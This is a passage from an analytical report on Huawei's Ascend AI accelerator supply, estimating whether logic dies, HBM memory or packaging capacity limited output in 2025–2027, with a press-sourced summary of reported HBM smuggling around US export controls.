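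Real defects tend to cluster, which spares some large dies that the formula would count as lost. Huawei can also use dies with some faulty cores. Wccftech describes the 20% as the yield of fully functional chips. The 910B seems to need only 20 of the die's 25 cores, so some of the other 80% could go into 910Bs. Each 910C die uses 24 cores, according to Huawei's CloudMatrix384 paper, so it can have at most one faulty core.

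The bigger uncertainty is the yield of N+3 itself, which nobody has published. It may be lower than on SMIC's older 7-nanometre process, because finer patterns need more exposures. A Korean press report reposted on SemiWiki projected a yield of about 30% for SMIC's 5-nanometre process and a price 50% above TSMC's, but gave no die size.

### When do the TSMC-made dies run out?

The stockpile of TSMC dies that Huawei obtained through Sophgo probably ran out during 2026. SemiAnalysis calculated that the 2.9 million dies were enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. The Ascends shipped in 2024 and 2025 contain about 2 million dies. If 80% of packages survived assembly, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei used about 2.5 million dies to make them, which left 0.4 million at the start of 2026.

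Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 430,000 910Cs in 2026, which would take about 90,000 dies a month at the same packaging yield. At that rate, the remaining stock would last until the end of May. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected it to run out within nine months, which is nearly the same date, although this calculation also uses their stockpile and shipment figures.

Using SMIC's dies as well could have made Huawei's stock of TSMC dies last longer. If a fifth of the dies used before 2026 came from SMIC, the stock would have lasted until about November. If Huawei had only the 2 million TSMC dies in CSIS' minimum figure and used none from SMIC, it would have run out in autumn 2025. Either way, the stock adds at most a few hundred thousand accelerators to the 2026 supply and probably none in 2027.

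### Estimates for 2025, 2026 and 2027

Morgan Stanley expected SMIC to make 7,000 wafers a month in 2025, mainly for Ascend. Over a year, that is enough for about 0.7 million 910Cs at a 20% yield or 1 million at 30%. Patel and colleagues forecast enough SMIC dies for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, equivalent to about 1.25 million two-die packages. Elsewhere in the same article, they estimate that Huawei could have made 1.175 million Ascends in 2025, instead of 805,000, with enough memory for all its logic.

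The next table applies several assumptions to 2026, when Huawei's new chips have 400-square-millimetre dies. The 11,000 wafers are Nikkei's 20,000 minus 9,000 for phones. The 20,000 is the most that Patel and colleagues include in their baseline for Ascend. The 38% and 48% yields correspond to 20% and 30% on the older, larger die. The 20% column allows for a much worse yield on N+3.

| Wafers a month for Ascend | 20% yield | 38% yield | 48% yield |
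|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 1.2 million | 2.3 million | 2.9 million |
| 11,000 | 1.9 million | 3.6 million | 4.5 million |
| 20,000 | 3.4 million | 6.5 million | 8.2 million |

The most plausible results run from 1.2 to 3.6 million packages. Reaching 8 million would require a good yield on a new process and more wafers than Nikkei's sources say China had to spare. Patel and colleagues wrote that SMIC could supply logic for more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, a figure near the top of the table. A 910C needs larger dies, so 5 million of them would take about 30,000 wafers a month even at a 35% yield.

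Forecasts of finished accelerators for 2026 are much lower. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies of all kinds, according to Particle.news' summary in *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. Epoch AI later estimated 1.5 million accelerators and noted that the Wall Street Journal had reported that Huawei expected the same number.

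Epoch AI based its estimate on memory supply, so wafer supply provides a separate check. Making the 1.07 million 950s it estimates, plus the 910Cs that the TSMC stockpile can't cover, would take 7,400 to 11,100 SMIC wafers a month at 80% packaging yield. Even Nikkei's low figure leaves about that many wafers after phone chips. But at that low figure, poor SMIC yields would leave no wafers for Cambricon or anyone else.

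Patel and colleagues expect SMIC's advanced capacity to grow by a third in 2027. The same growth would raise the 2026 range to between 1.6 and 4.8 million two-die packages. A 960DT with four compute dies would use twice as many dies per package. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, uses a deliberately "very aggressive" assumption of 4 million chips for 2027. It also described its 2025 figure of 800,000 as aggressive, but SemiAnalysis and Epoch both estimate that Huawei made almost exactly that many.

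If China reached the goal of 100,000 wafers a month that Nikkei reported, the 2027 range would be far too low. But reaching it would require a fivefold increase in one to two years, and the wafers would come too late to affect most of that year's accelerators.

### What Huawei said about the shortage

In February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping that he was less worried than before about China's lack of advanced chips, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. But Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said while taking questions at the company's September 2026 conference in Shanghai that Huawei supplies as many Ascends as it can produce and is still far from meeting demand in China, according to Huxiu's summary of the session, *华为轮值董事长* (2026). He wanted suppliers to expand faster.

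Xu expected the world's supply of AI hardware to catch up with demand around 2029, and China's supply perhaps later. The 950PR was on the market but not yet in large numbers. Systems with the 950DT were still in testing, and he expected volume supply at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. That schedule makes Epoch's forecast of 320,000 950DTs for 2026 look high, unless Huawei is building up stock before it ships.

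When asked which production steps were the main bottleneck, Xu didn't name one. He said China's problem was much the same as the world's and gave optical modules and memory as examples of short supply. Later that month, Yu told reporters that China's advanced chip capacity was very limited and that Ascend and Huawei's phones both drew on it. Huxiu also reports Yu as saying that the capacity was tight but broadly enough for the phones Huawei planned to ship.

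Yu's account conflicts with the 2025 forecast by Patel and colleagues that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck by the end of that year. Huawei has a reason to emphasize shortages, since it wants suppliers to invest, but it gains little from telling phone buyers that its chips are scarce. Yu's remarks fit Nikkei's low wafer count much better than the 60,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis expected for 2026.

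## How many accelerators could the available memory supply?

The memory Huawei could get was probably enough for 0.8 to 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, but at least half of those use HiBL, a slower memory that is probably not HBM in the usual sense. In 2027, at the yields reported late in 2026, Chinese-made HBM could supply roughly 180,000 to 1.1 million Ascends, depending on which model uses it. These ranges rest on analysts' estimates and anonymous sources.

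### The foreign stockpile

China obtained about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, most of them before US controls took effect, according to Patel and colleagues. Samsung supplied 11.4 million directly. The remaining 1.6 million came from other suppliers and by other routes, and presumably include the SK Hynix stacks found in the 910C teardowns. The teardowns confirm which companies made the memory Huawei used, but not the total number of stacks.

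At eight stacks per package, 13 million stacks would be enough for 1.6 million 910Cs if Huawei got all of them and every package survived assembly. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stacks and that 80% of packages survive assembly, which reduces the total to about 1 million.

The amount left at the start of 2026 is harder to estimate. Epoch AI subtracts the memory in about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, plus packaging losses, and estimates that enough remained for 280,000 more 910Cs. SemiAnalysis' shipment figures for 2024 and 2025 are higher. With those figures and the same assumptions, Huawei would have used about 9.8 million of its 10.4 million stacks, leaving enough for only about 60,000 910Cs. That fits Patel and colleagues' forecast that the foreign memory would run out by the end of 2025.

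### The December 2024 rule and how memory got past it

The US Commerce Department announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance from 31 December. Patel and colleagues report that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, more than half of the stockpile. The press had discussed the restrictions for months beforehand, so buyers had time to prepare.

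The rule covers any HBM with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. An HBM2E stack that delivers 400 gigabytes per second from 96 square millimetres has about twice that. The rule therefore covers the memory in the 910C, although Patel and colleagues say it applies only to more advanced types.

Stan (2026) explains in *HBM smuggling* that the US bans exports of HBM on its own, but whether a finished package containing HBM can be exported depends on its processor. Smugglers have reportedly used this gap, in a scheme first described in The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea*.

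According to Stan's summary, one smuggler runs a chip design firm whose processors are too weak for data centres. Packagers in several Asian countries, including Taiwan and South Korea, attach the Korean companies' HBM to these processors, and the packages go to Hong Kong under the processor's export code. Couriers and commuters carry them into mainland China in luggage and car boots. Workshops then heat the packages until the solder softens, remove the memory and throw the processors away.

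The smugglers pay for advanced packaging and then undo it, which damages the memory stacks. Many crack or warp. Even a stack that looks intact has been assembled into the decoy and removed from it, and must then survive another round of soldering in an Ascend. If each recovered stack had a 5% chance of hidden damage, there would be only a 66% chance that all eight stacks in a package were undamaged.

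The evidence for the scheme is thin. TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* notes that it relies heavily on anonymous dealers and includes no shipment volumes, seizures or company names. But Patel and colleagues alleged in 2025 that CoAsia Electronics and Faraday had already used a similar method, supplying non-functional chips with HBM to China. They thought that trade had stopped after they exposed it.

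Epoch AI tried to estimate the volume from the two companies' monthly revenue. It treated revenue above the usual level as smuggling income, converted it to memory at $15 per gigabyte, and got enough for 80,000 950DTs in 2026. Epoch AI calls this estimate highly speculative. A Shenzhen broker told The Information that one HBM3E unit now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a unit is a stack of 24 or 36 gigabytes, that is $110 to $170 per gigabyte. Smugglers' margins and broken stacks would explain part of the difference from $15, but if the two companies also charged more than $15, they sold less memory for the same income.

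### CXMT's late start

China's main hope for domestic HBM is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), its largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers. Zuhair reports in *China’s CXMT Ships Out HBM3 Samples to Huawei* that Huawei has received samples of CXMT's HBM3. But Mujtaba reports in *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* that volume production has been delayed to the second half of 2026.

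CXMT has also been working on the next generation, HBM3E. At the end of August 2026, Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips* relayed a report that CXMT had begun small-scale production and planned to expand it in 2027. It named Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head among the companies testing the memory, but not Huawei.

Two months later, *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (Reuters, 2026) gave a less optimistic account. One source expected only limited production to begin by the end of the year. Two sources put the yield at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and one said the memory performed more like HBM3 than HBM3E in tests. CXMT has sent customers a standard version and another with changes meant to raise the yield. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) still found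 no Chinese company making HBM in volume.

These reports make the earlier forecasts look too high. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI estimated that CXMT and XMC, a smaller memory maker in Wuhan, could supply enough memory for 240,000 950DTs with 96 gigabytes each.

Epoch AI's estimate assumes a realistic yield. It uses SemiAnalysis' figures for CXMT's HBM production, which rise from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. Given this gradual increase and a five-month wait between starting a wafer and finishing an accelerator, about 90,000 wafers could go into accelerators finished in 2026. If a memory die covers 120 square millimetres, a wafer holds about 530, enough for 66 stacks of eight. Huawei's 240,000 950DTs would then require about 24% of CXMT's possible stacks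 to work, assuming 80% packaging yield and Epoch AI's split of the output. That is in the middle of Reuters' range, so the estimate is more likely to be wrong about timing than about yield.

### A shortage of DRAM or of stacking?

Making HBM is partly a packaging job. A memory factory produces DRAM dies on a wafer, and it or a partner etches TSVs through them and fills the holes with copper. The assembler thins the wafer to a few tens of micrometres, adds microbumps, then tests the dies and cuts them apart. It stacks eight or twelve working dies on a base die, which connects the stack to the interposer. It usually bonds the dies with heat and pressure, then fills the gaps with resin and tests the finished stack.

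Ordinary DRAM doesn't seem to limit HBM supply. CXMT could already process about 250,000 wafers a month in September 2025, and Patel and colleagues argue that less than half of its capacity could supply tens of millions of HBM stacks. SemiAnalysis estimates that HBM takes only about 9% of CXMT's wafers in 2026. But CXMT had not yet installed the extra tools needed to convert its standard lines to HBM.

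Huawei's product mix also suggests that China has spare DRAM. If Epoch AI is right that the 950PR uses something like LPDDR, Huawei's reported plan for 750,000 of them requires 96 million gigabytes of it. The 240,000 950DTs would need 23 million gigabytes of HBM, so Huawei expected to get about four times as much of the simpler memory. CXMT also has a commercial reason to keep making ordinary DRAM in a record year, because at a 25% yield most of an HBM wafer is wasted.

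Reuters' yield figures don't show where the failures occur. If CXMT's 25% and SK Hynix's 70% refer to finished stacks of eight pre-tested dies, each die is bonded successfully about 84% of the time at CXMT and 96% at SK Hynix, since all eight bonds must succeed. At 84% per die, a stack of twelve would succeed only 12% of the time. But a total yield of 25% could equally mean that half the DRAM dies fail their test because of faults in wafer fabrication, and half the stacks fail later because of faults in packaging.

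CXMT is setting up subsidiaries for HBM packaging in Shanghai, and JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to make TSVs and stack CXMT's dies, according to Patel and colleagues. The big Korean and American memory makers make their own TSVs and stack their own dies. XMC issued a tender in March 2024 for an HBM line of 3,000 wafers a month, the South China Morning Post reported. Quliang's three planned HBM lines won't be ready until 2028.

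US controls affect some of these steps much more than others. The table follows Epoch AI, except for the information on heat-and-pressure bonding, which comes from Patel and colleagues.

| Step | Mostly DRAM or packaging work | US export controls on the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Etching TSVs | Between the two | On Lam Research's, not on Tokyo Electron's |
| Filling TSVs | Between the two | Yes |
| Thinning wafers | Packaging | Limited |
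| Temporary bonding | Packaging | No |
| Cutting dies apart | Packaging | No |
| Bonding with heat and pressure | Packaging | On advanced machines, such as Hanmi's for HBM3 |
| Hybrid bonding of whole wafers | Packaging | No |

Patel and colleagues don't think the restriction on Hanmi's machines matters much, because older machines can do the same job, though more slowly. CXMT can also buy leading TSV equipment from Japan. Inexperience may therefore explain more of the low yield than missing machines do.

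Because stacking memory is packaging work, the memory shortage is partly a packaging shortage. Stacking can also compete with accelerator assembly, since JCET, Tongfu and Quliang could use the same thinning machines, cleanrooms and engineers for either job. SJSemi can't relieve the shortage by running its 2.5D lines faster, because those lines need finished stacks.

### What are HiBL and HiZQ?

Huawei calls the memory in the Ascend 950PR HiBL 1.0 and the memory in the 950DT HiZQ 2.0. It publishes the capacity and bandwidth of each, but not the number of data wires or the speed of each wire. The table shows how fast each wire would have to run to reach the published bandwidth, for several plausible numbers of wires.

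| Memory | Total bandwidth | Assumed data wires | Required rate per wire |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiBL 1.0 | 1.6 TB/s | 8 blocks × 256 | 6.3 Gb/s |
| HiBL 1.0 | 1.6 TB/s | 8 blocks × 1,024 | 1.6 Gb/s |
| HiZQ 2.0 | 4 TB/s | 4 stacks × 1,024 | 7.8 Gb/s |
| HiZQ 2.0 | 4 TB/s | 4 stacks × 2,048 | 3.9 Gb/s |

The Atlas 350 card has seven eighths of the announced capacity and bandwidth, which suggests that the full memory consists of eight HiBL blocks. If each block had 256 wires, each wire would run at about the top speed of LPDDR5. The wires would run more slowly than HBM2's if each block had 1,024 of them, as a standard HBM stack does, and that would waste most of the benefit of a wide interface. This supports Epoch AI's view that HiBL is close to LPDDR, though a custom design could have some other width.

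HiZQ is much more like standard HBM. The 950DT has four stacks of it, according to Huawei documentation cited by Epoch AI. The 96-gigabyte version probably uses stacks of eight dies instead of twelve, which are easier for CXMT to make. It is unlikely to be a 144-gigabyte version with one faulty stack, because that would leave 108 gigabytes and only 3 terabytes per second of bandwidth.

At the standard width, each HiZQ wire would have to run at 7.8 gigabits per second, faster than HBM3's 6.4 but within the range of HBM3E. Four stacks at HBM3 speed would give only 3.3 terabytes per second. If CXMT's memory performs like HBM3, HiZQ must either have more wires or come from somewhere else. Downing points out that Huawei ships its own HBM without naming the source. Huawei could have designed the base die and the interface while another company made the DRAM, so calling the memory "in-house" doesn't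 mean Huawei manufactured it.

The 950PR reduces Huawei's need for HBM, but Patel and colleagues consider LPDDR unsuitable for serving leading language models at large scale. The 950PR avoids part of this problem by specialising in prefill, though other chips still have to generate the answers. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's published plans through 2029 include no further chips with bandwidth as low as the 950PR's.

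### Customers asked to bring their own memory

In early November 2026, The Information reported that Huawei had told some customers the Ascend 960DT would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and had asked some of them to find the memory themselves. *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) dates the request to early December, but Stan had already described it on 4 November. Huawei may have repeated the request, or Peddie may have the date wrong.

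The 960DT's specifications fit the report. If the chip has eight stacks, each must supply 36 gigabytes at 1.2 terabytes per second, which is what the Korean companies' twelve-die HBM3E provides. Eight stacks at HBM3 speed would deliver only about 6.6 terabytes per second. To supply the chip as announced, CXMT would have to improve both the speed of its memory and its die stacking.

A customer can't add HBM to a finished accelerator, so it would have to deliver the stacks to Huawei or the packaging plant before assembly. The parties would also have to agree on who pays when a bad joint ruins the stacks. The plant might receive small batches from different makers, some recovered from decoy packages, and would need to test them all.

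The memory would also be very expensive. Eight stacks would cost $32,000 at the broker's price of $4,000 each. Reuters reported in September that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a complete 950DT card, up 20% to 50% in two months because of HBM costs. Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, at which the 950DT would match Nvidia's B300 in memory bandwidth per dollar. At the new price, which is nearly twice as high, it offers only about half as much as the B300.

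### A wider stack made of whole wafers

Huawei is also working on a custom HBM with 4,096 data wires, twice as many as HBM4. A draft programme dated 23 November lists its paper for the International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC) in February 2027, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026). *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the paper's title mentions 64 channels, memory controllers and five layers made by hybrid-bonding whole wafers. Each channel therefore has 64 data wires, as in HBM3 and HBM4.

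The extra width would let Huawei use slower DRAM, which would suit China because its DRAM is behind in speed. Eight such stacks could reach the 960DT's 9.6 terabytes per second with 2.3 gigabits per second on each wire, compared with 9.4 for stacks of standard HBM3E width. The title also suggests that the memory controllers sit inside the stack, which could free space on the compute die.

The design moves much of the difficulty into packaging. On one layer of an interposer, 4,096 wires spaced as in the Occamy research processor would be about 17 millimetres across. That is wider than the side of an ordinary HBM stack, so the interposer would need at least two layers for data, or finer wiring.

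Bonding whole wafers also prevents the manufacturer from picking out the good dies first. If 90% of the dies on each of five wafers work, 59% of the stacks contain five good ones, before any bonding failures. At 70%, the share falls to 17%. Spare memory cells can make some faulty dies usable. China has a head start in this kind of bonding, because the memory maker YMTC already uses it for flash memory, and foreign wafer bonders are still available. SJSemi's hybrid-bonding process had not reached production by mid-2026.

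Capacity could also be a problem. If one of the five layers holds the controllers and the other four hold 3 gigabytes each, a stack has 12 gigabytes, and a 960DT would need 24 stacks to reach 288 gigabytes. Huawei could use denser or larger dies, but the paper's title doesn't give a capacity, a data rate or a manufacturer. ISSCC papers often describe test chips, so the listing isn't evidence of a product. The conference also comes too late for the design to help with the first 960DTs.

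### How many Ascends in 2026 and 2027?

The high case for 2026 is Epoch AI's median estimate. The low case uses the smaller remaining stockpile and leaves out the 950DT, since Huawei expected it to be available in volume only around the end of the year.

| Model | Memory source | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | Foreign stockpile, stretched by smuggling in the high case | 60,000 | 430,000 |
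| 950PR | HiBL | 750,000 | 750,000 |
| 950DT | CXMT and XMC | Very few | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | Very few | 80,000 |
| Total | | About 0.8 million | 1.5 million |

The 750,000 figure is a production plan reported by Tom's Hardware, and Huawei may have missed it for reasons other than memory. Without the 950PR, the range would be 60,000 to 750,000.

The stockpile will probably be gone by 2027. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to be starting 55,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of that year. If wafer starts rise steadily and the five-month wait stays the same, about 400,000 wafers would end up in accelerators finished in 2027. The next table uses Epoch AI's assumptions that Huawei gets 70% of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's much smaller output, and that 80% of packages survive.

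| Model | Stacks per package | Share of stacks that work | Packages in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT, 96 GB | 4 of eight dies | 25% | 1.1 million |
| 960DT | 8 of twelve dies | 25% | 350,000 |
| 960DT | 8 of twelve dies | 12% | About 180,000 |

The rows are alternatives, because each uses all of the memory. The figures are valid only if the stacks are fast enough for the 960DT, which CXMT has yet to show. If CXMT raised its yield to 50%, it could supply twice as many packages as the first two rows show from the same number of wafers. Much of that gain might come from better stacking.

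## Does packaging, logic or memory limit Ascend output?

Memory probably limited Ascend output most in 2026 and will probably do so again in 2027. Logic is a close second and may already limit the 950PR, which apparently doesn't use scarce HBM. SJ Semiconductor (SJSemi), the leading packager, seems to have had spare machines in 2026, though perhaps not enough interposers. These conclusions are tentative because, in the pessimistic cases, the three limits are so close that one wrong estimate would change their order.

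### A model with three inputs

Every accelerator needs logic dies, memory and a place on an assembly line, so the scarcest of the three sets the output:

**Accelerators = Y × the smallest of (D / d, M / m, S)**

D is the number of good logic dies available in a year, and d is the number in each package. M and m are the corresponding numbers for memory stacks. S is the number of packages the assembly lines can start, and Y is the share that survive assembly. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* similarly converts chip volumes for designers such as Google and Amazon into logic wafers, interposer packaging and HBM.

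Suppose Huawei has 2 million dies, 6 million memory stacks and the capacity to assemble 900,000 packages. A 910C takes two dies and eight stacks, so the dies are enough for 1 million packages and the memory for 750,000. Memory is the limit, and if 80% of the packages work, Huawei gets 600,000 accelerators.

A failed package wastes all three inputs, so a low Y reduces output without changing which input limits it. Raising Y from 75%, the rate CSIS' sources implied in early 2025, to 90% would increase output by 20% whatever the bottleneck was, so assembly quality matters even when there are plenty of machines.

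The table shows how many finished accelerators each input would allow if the other two were unlimited. It uses Epoch AI's assumption that 80% of packages survive.

| Year and case | Logic (millions) | Memory (millions) | Packaging (millions) | Smallest input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, low | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Unclear |
| 2025, high | 2.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | Memory |
| 2026, low | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Memory, narrowly |
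| 2026, high | 2.9 | 1.5 | 2.2 | Memory |
| 2027, low | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Memory, narrowly |
| 2027, high | 3.8 | 1.9 | 2.6 | Memory |

The logic figures for 2025 include what was left of the TSMC stockpile. The memory figures for 2026 and 2027 include 750,000 950PRs a year, Huawei's reported target for 2026. For 2027, the low case adds 180,000 960DTs with four compute dies each, and the high case adds 1.1 million 950DTs.

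The packaging column is the least certain. The low figure for 2025 is SemiAnalysis's estimate of how many Ascends Huawei shipped, since the assembly lines must have packaged at least that many. At 80% yield, this would have taken about 3,200 interposer wafers a month. The low figure for 2026 adds about 200,000 packages from equipment that SJSemi installed in the first half of the year. That estimate comes from the fall in the value of SJSemi's uninstalled equipment and the cost per wafer of its 16,000-wafer project.

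The high packaging figures include 54% of that project's wafers for Ascend, plus 400,000 packages from JCET in 2027. The 2025 figure is generous because much of the project may not have been running that year. If half of it was running, the figure would be 1.1 million, slightly below the high figure for memory.

The low case for 2025 can't be used to identify a bottleneck, because its packaging figure is the actual output. In that case, Huawei's shipments that year used more than 90% of the memory but only about two thirds of the logic, so memory was much closer to running out than logic.

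The rows also assume that all three inputs are at their low values or all three are at their high values, but the inputs can vary separately. Mixing the 2026 values gives eight combinations. Memory is the limit in five, logic in one, packaging in one, and logic and packaging jointly in the last. The eight aren't equally likely, but memory stops being the limit only if its supply is near its high value while logic or packaging is near its low one.

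This is quite possible for logic. Nikkei's figure leaves 11,000 wafers a month for Ascend. At a 20% yield on SMIC's new process, that would be enough logic for about 1.5 million accelerators, the same as the high figure for memory.

### The 950PR complicates the answer

HBM supply was enough for only 60,000 to 750,000 accelerators in 2026, so memory is very likely the limit for the 910C and the 950DT, which both need HBM. The 950PR uses HiBL, which is probably closer to ordinary low-power memory. The table assumes that HiBL supply set Huawei's target for the 950PR, but there is no evidence of that.

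If HiBL was plentiful, Huawei could have used its spare logic dies and assembly lines to make more 950PRs. Buyers would probably have taken them, since the quoted price of a 950PR card rose by about a third during the year. More expensive memory may explain part of the rise, but a shortage of logic dies would also explain it. In the low case for 2026, SMIC made enough dies for the few 910Cs and about 900,000 950PRs, not far above the target of 750,000 950PRs. If yield were slightly worse, or phones took a few thousand more wafers a month, the supply of logic dies would limit output.

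In September 2026, Huawei's Eric Xu gave memory as an example of a part in short supply, while Richard Yu said that Ascend and Huawei's phones were drawing on the same very limited chip capacity. Both could be right if memory limits the HBM models and logic limits the 950PR.

Huawei's designs also suggest that it has been more worried about logic and memory than about packaging. It made the 950's compute dies smaller, which gives more good dies per wafer, and designed a version without standard HBM, but it also plans larger packages that will need more assembly work. Huawei would have less reason to choose these designs if it were mainly short of assembly lines, though the plan for larger packages also reflects SMIC's inability to make denser transistors.

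### What SJSemi's accounts suggest

If a shortage of packaging machines had limited Ascend output, SJSemi's packaging sales should have risen soon after it installed new machines, because dies and memory would already have been available to package. Sales followed this pattern until 2025. Chen and Li put SJSemi's multi-die packaging revenue at 0.086 billion yuan in 2022, 0.745 billion in 2023, 2.079 billion in 2024 and 1.782 billion in the first half of 2025.

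SJ Semiconductor reports that its multi-die revenue then grew by only 2.61% in the first half of 2026, to about 1.83 billion yuan. Over the same period, the company put new equipment into use and had about an eighth more employees than a year earlier.

SJSemi says that the core materials for multi-die packaging were in tight supply. It also lists limited capacity for advanced chip processes as a business risk that could reduce demand for its services. This is a general warning rather than a report of an actual shortage, but if SMIC makes fewer dies, SJSemi has fewer to package.

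SJSemi's other businesses did better. Revenue rose by 13.55% in bumping and wafer testing and by 10.60% in wafer-level packaging. SJSemi attributes the growth in bumping and testing mainly to high-performance computing, and partly to automotive and industrial uses. Logic wafers go through bumping before their dies go into a 2.5D package, so if a shortage of logic wafers had caused the slowdown, bumping should have slowed too. The pattern fits a shortage of memory or interposers better, though SJSemi also bumps many chips that have nothing to do with Ascend.

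The third quarter is a better test, because equipment installed late in the first half could hardly have affected first-half sales. According to *盛合晶微加码先进封装 扩产筑牢AI算力底座* (2026), a short report on the Chinese financial site 中财网, SJSemi's revenue was 5.120 billion yuan in the first nine months and 1.713 billion in the third quarter, which was less than 1% above the average of the previous two quarters. Net profit for the nine months was 636 million yuan, so the third quarter contributed about 187 million, compared with 258 million in the second.

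These figures aren't split by business, so multi-die sales could have grown while sales in the other businesses shrank, though probably not on a large scale. Chen and Li note that the first quarter is usually slow for wafer-level packaging, so this business would normally do better in the third quarter than in the first half.

### Other explanations for the slowdown

SJSemi may have cut prices. After a 20% cut, revenue growth of 2.61% would have required about 28% more packaging work. Such a deep cut is improbable because the whole company's production costs rose by only 9.8% and its gross profit rose slightly, from 1.01 to 1.03 billion yuan. A 5% cut with 8% more work would fit the accounts well, and would still mean that packaging volume grew slowly.

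Customers could also have started supplying interposers that SJSemi used to buy for them. SJSemi would then charge less per package without packaging fewer chips. But it already earns most of its money by processing wafers that customers supply, and it doesn't mention any change in this arrangement between 2025 and 2026 in its accounts.

A change in product mix is more plausible. If the 950PR doesn't need a silicon interposer, a shift from the 910C to the 950PR would give SJSemi more logic dies to bump and less 2.5D assembly to do, which matches the growth rates of the two businesses. The shift would also be an indirect effect of the HBM shortage, since Huawei probably designed the 950PR to avoid HBM.

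Finally, Huawei may have moved some orders to JCET, Tongfu or Quliang. If SJSemi's multi-die sales had grown by 21%, the average annual growth that Yole forecasts for the world market, they would have been about 330 million yuan higher in the first half of 2026. JCET's most advanced subsidiary had sales of only 204 million yuan in all of 2025, so it would have had to expand very quickly to take over that much work. Huawei would also have been sending scarce memory to a less experienced company while SJSemi had spare capacity. Huawei might do that to develop a second supplier, but probably not for a large share of its output.

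At a results briefing on 16 September, SJ Semiconductor said that conditions in its customers' markets, its mix of customers and products, and the supply of core materials had all affected its results. It did not say how much each factor contributed.

Even a shortage of materials could partly be a packaging problem. Unnamed industry sources said the scarce materials were HBM and high-end interposers. In the model, too few interposers would reduce S, the number of packages the lines can start, just as too few bonding machines would. The high packaging figures in the table assume enough interposers, but nobody has published how many SMIC or any other Chinese supplier makes. SJSemi's accounts are therefore good evidence that its machines didn't limit output in 2026, but weaker evidence that packaging as a whole didn't.

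### Published estimates and what they assumed

The published forecasts differ partly because some count accelerators and others count dies.

| Source | Date | 2025 | 2026 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 Ascends | 250,000–300,000 910Cs from Chinese HBM | Memory |
| JP Morgan, in 3DTested | 2025 | 600,000–650,000 large dies | 800,000–850,000 large dies | Logic, by implication |
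| Huawei's reported plan, in Particle.news | 2025 | About 300,000 910Cs | About 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies of all kinds | None named |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 Ascends | 1.5 million Ascends | Memory |

**Memory.** Patel and colleagues argued in September 2025 that Huawei would run out of foreign HBM by the end of the year. Without more, they expected it to make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026, although they calculated that SMIC's logic output would be enough for more than 5 million 910Cs. They also noted that Chinese negotiators had asked Washington to relax its HBM controls, but not for more access to TSMC or lithography tools. This suggests that memory is the tighter limit, though negotiators also choose requests they think the other side might grant.

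Events in 2026 support their view that HBM would be scarce. Stan reports that the price of HBM3E in China rose several-fold within a year and that Huawei asked some customers to find their own memory. Such a steep rise would be expected if buyers could use far more memory than they could get, although smugglers' growing risks may also have raised the price.

But their forecast of falling output was probably wrong. They assumed that smuggling would largely stop and that slower memory was unsuitable for large-scale use, but Huawei then built the 950PR around slower memory. According to 中财网's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026), which summarises brokers' research, the 950PR was in volume production by late November, and ByteDance and Alibaba were placing orders and testing it. If Huawei came close to its target of 750,000, production of the 950PR alone nearly matched the company's total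 output in 2025.

Patel and colleagues also seem to have been too optimistic about logic, given Nikkei's low wafer count and Yu's remarks.

Epoch AI's estimate is a better guide to 2026 because it accounts for the 950PR and some smuggling. It adds up the Ascends that each source of memory could support, so it assumes rather than shows that memory is the limit. The Wall Street Journal's matching figure is a useful check, but both are forecasts and may be too high now that volume supply of the 950DT has slipped to the end of the year or early 2027. 中财网's summary attributes the tight supply of the 950DT to production capacity, not weak demand, but doesn't say which kind of capacity.

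**Logic.** JP Morgan's forecasts for SMIC are far lower than SemiAnalysis's. JP Morgan expected local factories to make at most 650,000 large dies for Huawei in all of 2025, while SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could get up to 1.2 million in the fourth quarter alone. JP Morgan counts in dies of about 700 square millimetres, so its 2026 forecast equals about 1.4 million of the 950's smaller dies by area. That is enough for roughly 600,000 finished accelerators at 80% packaging yield. If JP Morgan's forecast is right, logic would clearly be the limit, and Huawei couldn't have reached its target for the 950PR.

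Some of SemiAnalysis' higher projections look doubtful. 3DTested cites a SemiAnalysis projection of more than 5 million Ascend dies in the last quarter of 2026 if SMIC gave Ascend half its output at a yield below 50%. Half of 60,000 wafers a month would hold about 7.2 million of these dies over three months, so even a 50% yield would give only 3.6 million good ones.

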